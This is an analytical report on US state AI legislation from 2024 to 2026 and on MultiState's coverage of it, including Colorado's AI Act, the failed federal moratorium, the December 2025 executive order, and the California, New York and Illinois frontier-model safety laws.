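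The main disagreement is over who should look for bias. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the software rejects older people twice as often as younger ones. An impact assessment could find that pattern before anyone sued, and SB 189 has no substitute for these assessments. But SB 205 never took effect, so there is no evidence from Colorado that its assessments would have caught much bias or cost as much as businesses feared.

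MultiState's predictions were more accurate for Colorado than for the rest of the country. In December 2025, it correctly predicted that Colorado's law would probably never take effect as written and would end up emphasizing transparency over impact assessments. Connecticut also settled for a more limited law. Its governor signed a law on 29 May 2026 with targeted requirements for several uses of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

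### The ten-year moratorium

Colorado's law also served as an argument for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) explained that they chose this bill because budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule requires everything in a reconciliation bill to concern the budget, so the House attached the moratorium to $500 million for AI in the Commerce Department.

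The Senate version would instead have withheld broadband grants from states that regulated AI. At first, those states would have lost access to a $42 billion program. Senator Ted Cruz then limited the penalty to $500 million in new money, though Democrats argued that the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk. MultiState pointed out that a state might give up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but would be unlikely to give up its share of $42 billion.

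The House text had four exceptions. It exempted laws that remove obstacles to AI, laws that streamline permits or procurement for it, and reasonable fees that treat AI like other technology. It also exempted laws that impose no design, documentation, liability or similar requirements on AI, other than those imposed by federal law or by a law that applies generally. In June, MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) sorted existing types of state law by whether they would survive the moratorium.

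| Likely result | Types of law |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly blocked | Colorado's AI Act; chatbot disclosure; limits on AI in hiring, insurance reviews and pricing; AI rules in privacy laws |
| Probably blocked | Disclaimers on political deepfakes; crimes specific to AI fraud; bans on unauthorized digital replicas; rules for self-driving cars and facial recognition |
| Probably allowed | Incentives and training; general consumer protection, anti-discrimination and revenge porn laws; government's own use of AI |

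Deepfake laws were the hardest to classify as blocked or allowed. In May, the newsletter noted that the clause covered AI models but didn't mention the content they produce, so a law against sharing a fake might survive. By June, it said several kinds of deepfake law would probably be blocked. Based on MultiState's breakdown of the 2025 laws, a moratorium that covered only mandates on private companies would have blocked about a fifth of them, while one that also covered every deepfake law would have blocked two-thirds. The true figure would probably have been in between, because many deepfake laws simply extend general laws on intimate images.

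The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, supported the broader reading for at least one kind of law. It concluded that a later Senate version would probably apply to laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation. That worried Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. According to the Center for American Progress, Blackburn said the clause could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

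The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, though the margin exaggerates the opposition because Cruz also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The opposition was still broad, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators. Polis had signed the law that the moratorium's supporters cited most, but he supported the moratorium and wanted to give Congress time to write a national standard.

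### The December 2025 executive order

After the vote, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) warned that preemption could return. In November, House leaders tried to add it to the annual defense bill. MultiState responded with its analysis of the year's laws and asked what federal officials were trying to block, but it weakened its point with two errors. It gave 110 of 136 laws as 69%, when the figure is 81%, and it described all 26 laws with private-sector mandates as "broad" when only five were.

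The defense bill passed without a provision blocking state AI laws, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold broadband money from the states that had them. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the order also called for proposing to Congress a national law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

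An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't itself cancel a state law. MultiState thought the order's main tools were on "shaky legal grounds" and expected little immediate effect. It even suggested that some legislators might regulate AI more to distance themselves from an unpopular president.

The legal side of that forecast has held up fairly well, but the political side has not. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list of onerous laws, as MultiState reported in March 2026. In the same issue, however, MultiState attributed Virginia legislators' restraint to the threat to broadband money. In April, MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that a Tennessee senator agreed to remove the rules for powerful AI models from his bill after the White House intervened. In Missouri, a bill on AI liability met resistance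 because the state could have lost $900 million.

States were still increasingly regulating AI, the Associated Press reported in June 2026 in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*. Babwah Brennen's mid-year count of new laws was only slightly lower than in 2025.

### MultiState's own view of preemption

The AI newsletter mostly reports on preemption without arguing for or against it, but its wording is less neutral. In May 2025, it called the moratorium "an existential threat" to state regulation and wrote that its drafters had to "shoehorn" it into a budget bill. It can also repeat industry criticism as fact. The body of Volume 100 attributes the complaint that SB 205 was vague to industry groups, but the summary calls the discrimination standard "vague" without attribution.

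In December 2025, Kramer's *Morning MultiState* said that one national standard would "of course" be preferable to different state laws, but that no federal framework existed. It also defended states' ability to correct their own mistakes, citing Colorado as an example. This amounts to doubt about blocking state laws before a national standard exists. MultiState would also lose business under a long ban on state AI laws.

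### Federal bills in 2026

The White House published its plan for a national AI law on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress to pass one by the end of the year. Blackburn released her own 291-page draft around the same time, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed on 4 June with a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would block a California law on disclosing training data and move state safety rules for the most powerful models to the federal level, where state attorneys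 general could still enforce them.

This is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Most of what remains of Colorado's law would probably survive, because notices, explanations and human review all concern the use of AI. The duty on developers to document their systems is less certain to survive.

The draft still met strong opposition. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and more than 130 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, according to MLex's *Consumer groups warn against US Congress killing state AI enforcement* (2026). In late June, the leaders of neither chamber backed the bill, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). By early December, Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and Colorado's new law was due to take effect in less than a month.

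## Frontier-model bills from SB 1047 to the Illinois audit law

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Within two years, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a milder law on the safety of frontier models. MultiState calls such measures AI safety bills.

### SB 1047 as introduced

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. MultiState's *California’s Focus on AI Development* described it as possibly the most comprehensive state AI bill to date. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. After training, the developer would have had to test the model for "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in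 damage. It would also have had to certify its compliance to a new state office every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. Developers would therefore have had to consider what their models could do after other people modified them.

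MultiState wrote that the threshold would apply only to the most advanced models of the day, and named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That was probably wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power used to train AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25, about half. Both estimates are rough, but the one for GPT-4 would have to be almost five times too low for MultiState to be right. The first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. SB 1047 was therefore aimed at the next generation of models and probably covered none on the market when MultiState analyzed it.

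### How legislators amended the bill

The bill went through several major rounds of amendments in negotiations with industry. By 3 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), it covered a model only if the model also cost more than $100 million to train. Computing tends to get cheaper, so without that cost threshold the bill would gradually have reached smaller companies.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed third-party audits starting in 2028 and ending the "limited duty exemption", which relaxed the rules for models that developers could show were not hazardous. A mid-2024 version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

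The final text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaces that certification with a signed statement to the attorney general and requires audits starting in 2026. It also treats a company as the developer of a modified model if the company spends more than $10 million on further training and uses enough computing power. It keeps the bill's central duties, which require developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm and bar them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it.

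The law firm Pillsbury reported that the bill allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. Because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million, the maximum fine would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Newsom's veto

In October 2024, MultiState wrote that the veto of SB 1047 was not a huge surprise after intense lobbying by the technology industry and late opposition from California's members of Congress, led by Nancy Pelosi. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

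Newsom's reason for the veto did surprise MultiState. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. MultiState took this to mean that the bill didn't go far enough, and found the objection "particularly puzzling" because nobody had reported that Newsom took part in the negotiations, where he could have asked for more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, refused to believe that Newsom thought the bill was too narrow.

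But MultiState reported only part of the argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. These objections are related, because if size is a poor measure of danger, a size threshold will both miss some dangerous models and burden harmless uses of large ones.

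MultiState's suspicion looks reasonable in hindsight. The law that Newsom signed a year later has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and likewise does not cover smaller models. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller models may become dangerous and that it may then need to act. The law does more to address Newsom's other objections, since it replaces safety standards with disclosure and draws on an expert report he commissioned.

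### SB 53

Three academics led the group that wrote the report. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, so MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's draft followed the vetoed bill's principles. The final report came out in June 2025. Wiener's bill for that year, SB 53, had mainly covered protections for whistleblowers at AI companies until he expanded it in July to include the report's ideas on transparency.

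Wiener ended one of his messages about the new draft with "No liability". MultiState explained that month that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for releasing a model that caused critical harm. SB 53 instead required them to publish their safety protocols, with fines for failing to report properly. The signed law also lets California fine a large developer for ignoring its own safety plan, but it doesn't set a standard for how good that plan must be.

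Legislators strengthened the draft before weakening it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed requiring annual audits from 2030 and limiting the bill to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the committee. They also strengthened the bill in one respect, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

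Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a basic report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Only these larger developers face the law's fines.

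Volume 77 of the newsletter, MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), misdescribes SB 53. It says the law covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train and requires developers to designate a safety officer. The law contains neither provision. The errors may come from confusing SB 53 with SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost threshold and required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance. Yet the issue presents the cost threshold as an improvement on SB 1047.

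MultiState's other pieces were more accurate. In July, MultiState noted that the draft had no dollar threshold, and on 7 October *Morning MultiState* correctly gave the revenue threshold as $500 million. Volume 77 also wrongly reports that Newsom signed SB 7, on automated decisions at work, and lists AB 1018 once as vetoed and once as a new law on sexual deepfakes.

### New York's chapter amendments

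New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" rather than simply sign or veto a bill. She then signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes.

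Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with a near-copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated some of the original provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, with a memo that made her signature conditional on the changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

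The amendments removed the bill's strictest rule, a ban on releasing a model that the developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers now only have to report their assessment of the risk. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law also no longer covers distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one.

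Bores did keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The final law also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office, which can write further rules.

Anyone who looks up only the bill that the legislature first passed can miss later chapter amendments. In July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) still described New York's law as having thresholds of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, although the amendments had replaced both figures more than three months earlier. MultiState had correctly reported the new terms in January, before the legislature passed them.

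### Illinois and the first audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It copies New York's 72-hour deadline and most of California's definitions, and it is the first of these laws to require independent audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), this requirement "had eluded advocates of the earlier laws".

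Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

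The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. It doesn't directly test whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. SB 1047's audits would have been more demanding, because auditors would also have checked whether developers took reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

MultiState wrote that most of the Illinois law would take effect in 2027 and the audits in 2028, but it didn't mention that the duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028. In its first year, the law therefore requires basic model reports, incident reports and registration, but not the framework, which is its central safety plan. State agencies in New York and Illinois can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, although MultiState wrote that only the attorneys general can enforce the three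 laws.

The table compares SB 1047 with the three laws in their final form.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
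| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
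| Start | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

### MultiState's forecasts for New York and for audits

MultiState had predicted that if Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul would have political cover to sign the RAISE Act. She signed it eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. IAPP called it the first major state AI bill to pass despite that order, so the cover was probably useful. But the California law also gave Hochul a weaker text to demand in negotiations. MultiState foresaw that the two laws might become more alike, but not how much of the RAISE Act Hochul would try to replace.

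In January 2026, MultiState expected advocates to push for audit requirements in the existing laws. Illinois enacted an audit requirement that July, though in a new law rather than an amendment to California's or New York's. The push was easy to predict, since SB 1047, the RAISE Act as introduced and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 had all included audits, and Newsom's working group had recommended them. Its success was harder to predict, as MultiState wrote that, until Illinois acted, the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles.

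### Do matching laws weaken the case for preemption?

In October 2025, MultiState argued that similar laws in California and New York would help states answer a common argument for preemption, that they were creating a "patchwork". Lawyers who have compared the laws disagree about how similar they are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found "the same core regulatory template" in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Wiley called New York's law "another unique state standard", and Levi and colleagues wrote of an "emerging patchwork" after Illinois enacted its law.

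MultiState's argument holds up against the complaint that developers can't obey so many different laws at once. The three laws differ in strictness, but none forbids what another requires. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor that meets Illinois's standards will satisfy the main duties in all three states. It will still have to deal with three agencies, and New York's new office could add rules the other states don't have.

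Matching laws add force to the objection that a few large states shouldn't set AI policy for the whole country. OpenAI endorsed the shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. A shared template could also make preemption easier, because Congress would have a tested text to copy. Illinois has partly prepared for that, since its law lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

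### Too weak or too heavy?

Kramer's *Morning MultiState* called SB 53 "a small step" that "lays a foundation" for policymakers to build on. The second claim has held up well, since New York adopted much of SB 53's text within six months and Illinois added audits to it within ten.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilization, thinks SB 53 has a serious gap. She told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, should be a "huge, huge red flag". Someone who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards. But SB 53 requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, and by then a warning may be too late. Tsalidis preferred the RAISE Act, which at the time also covered thefts that only raised the risk of serious harm. The chapter amendments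 then replaced the RAISE Act's definition of a reportable incident with California's, and Illinois copied it, so all three laws now have the same gap.

Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator from Newport Beach, instead asked Wiener how legislators could know that the bill would not "stifle innovation". Wiener replied that the bill was "very light touch" and that a disaster could provoke a much harsher government reaction. Other critics argue that the evidence of catastrophic risk is still too limited to justify regulation.

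The details of the law support Wiener's description. When Newsom signed it, the Public Press counted only five companies large enough to face its main duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could receive one. Dixon's concern therefore seems overstated for now, but the same facts make it doubtful that the law will change what these companies do. From 1 January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents developers report, which will be the first official evidence.
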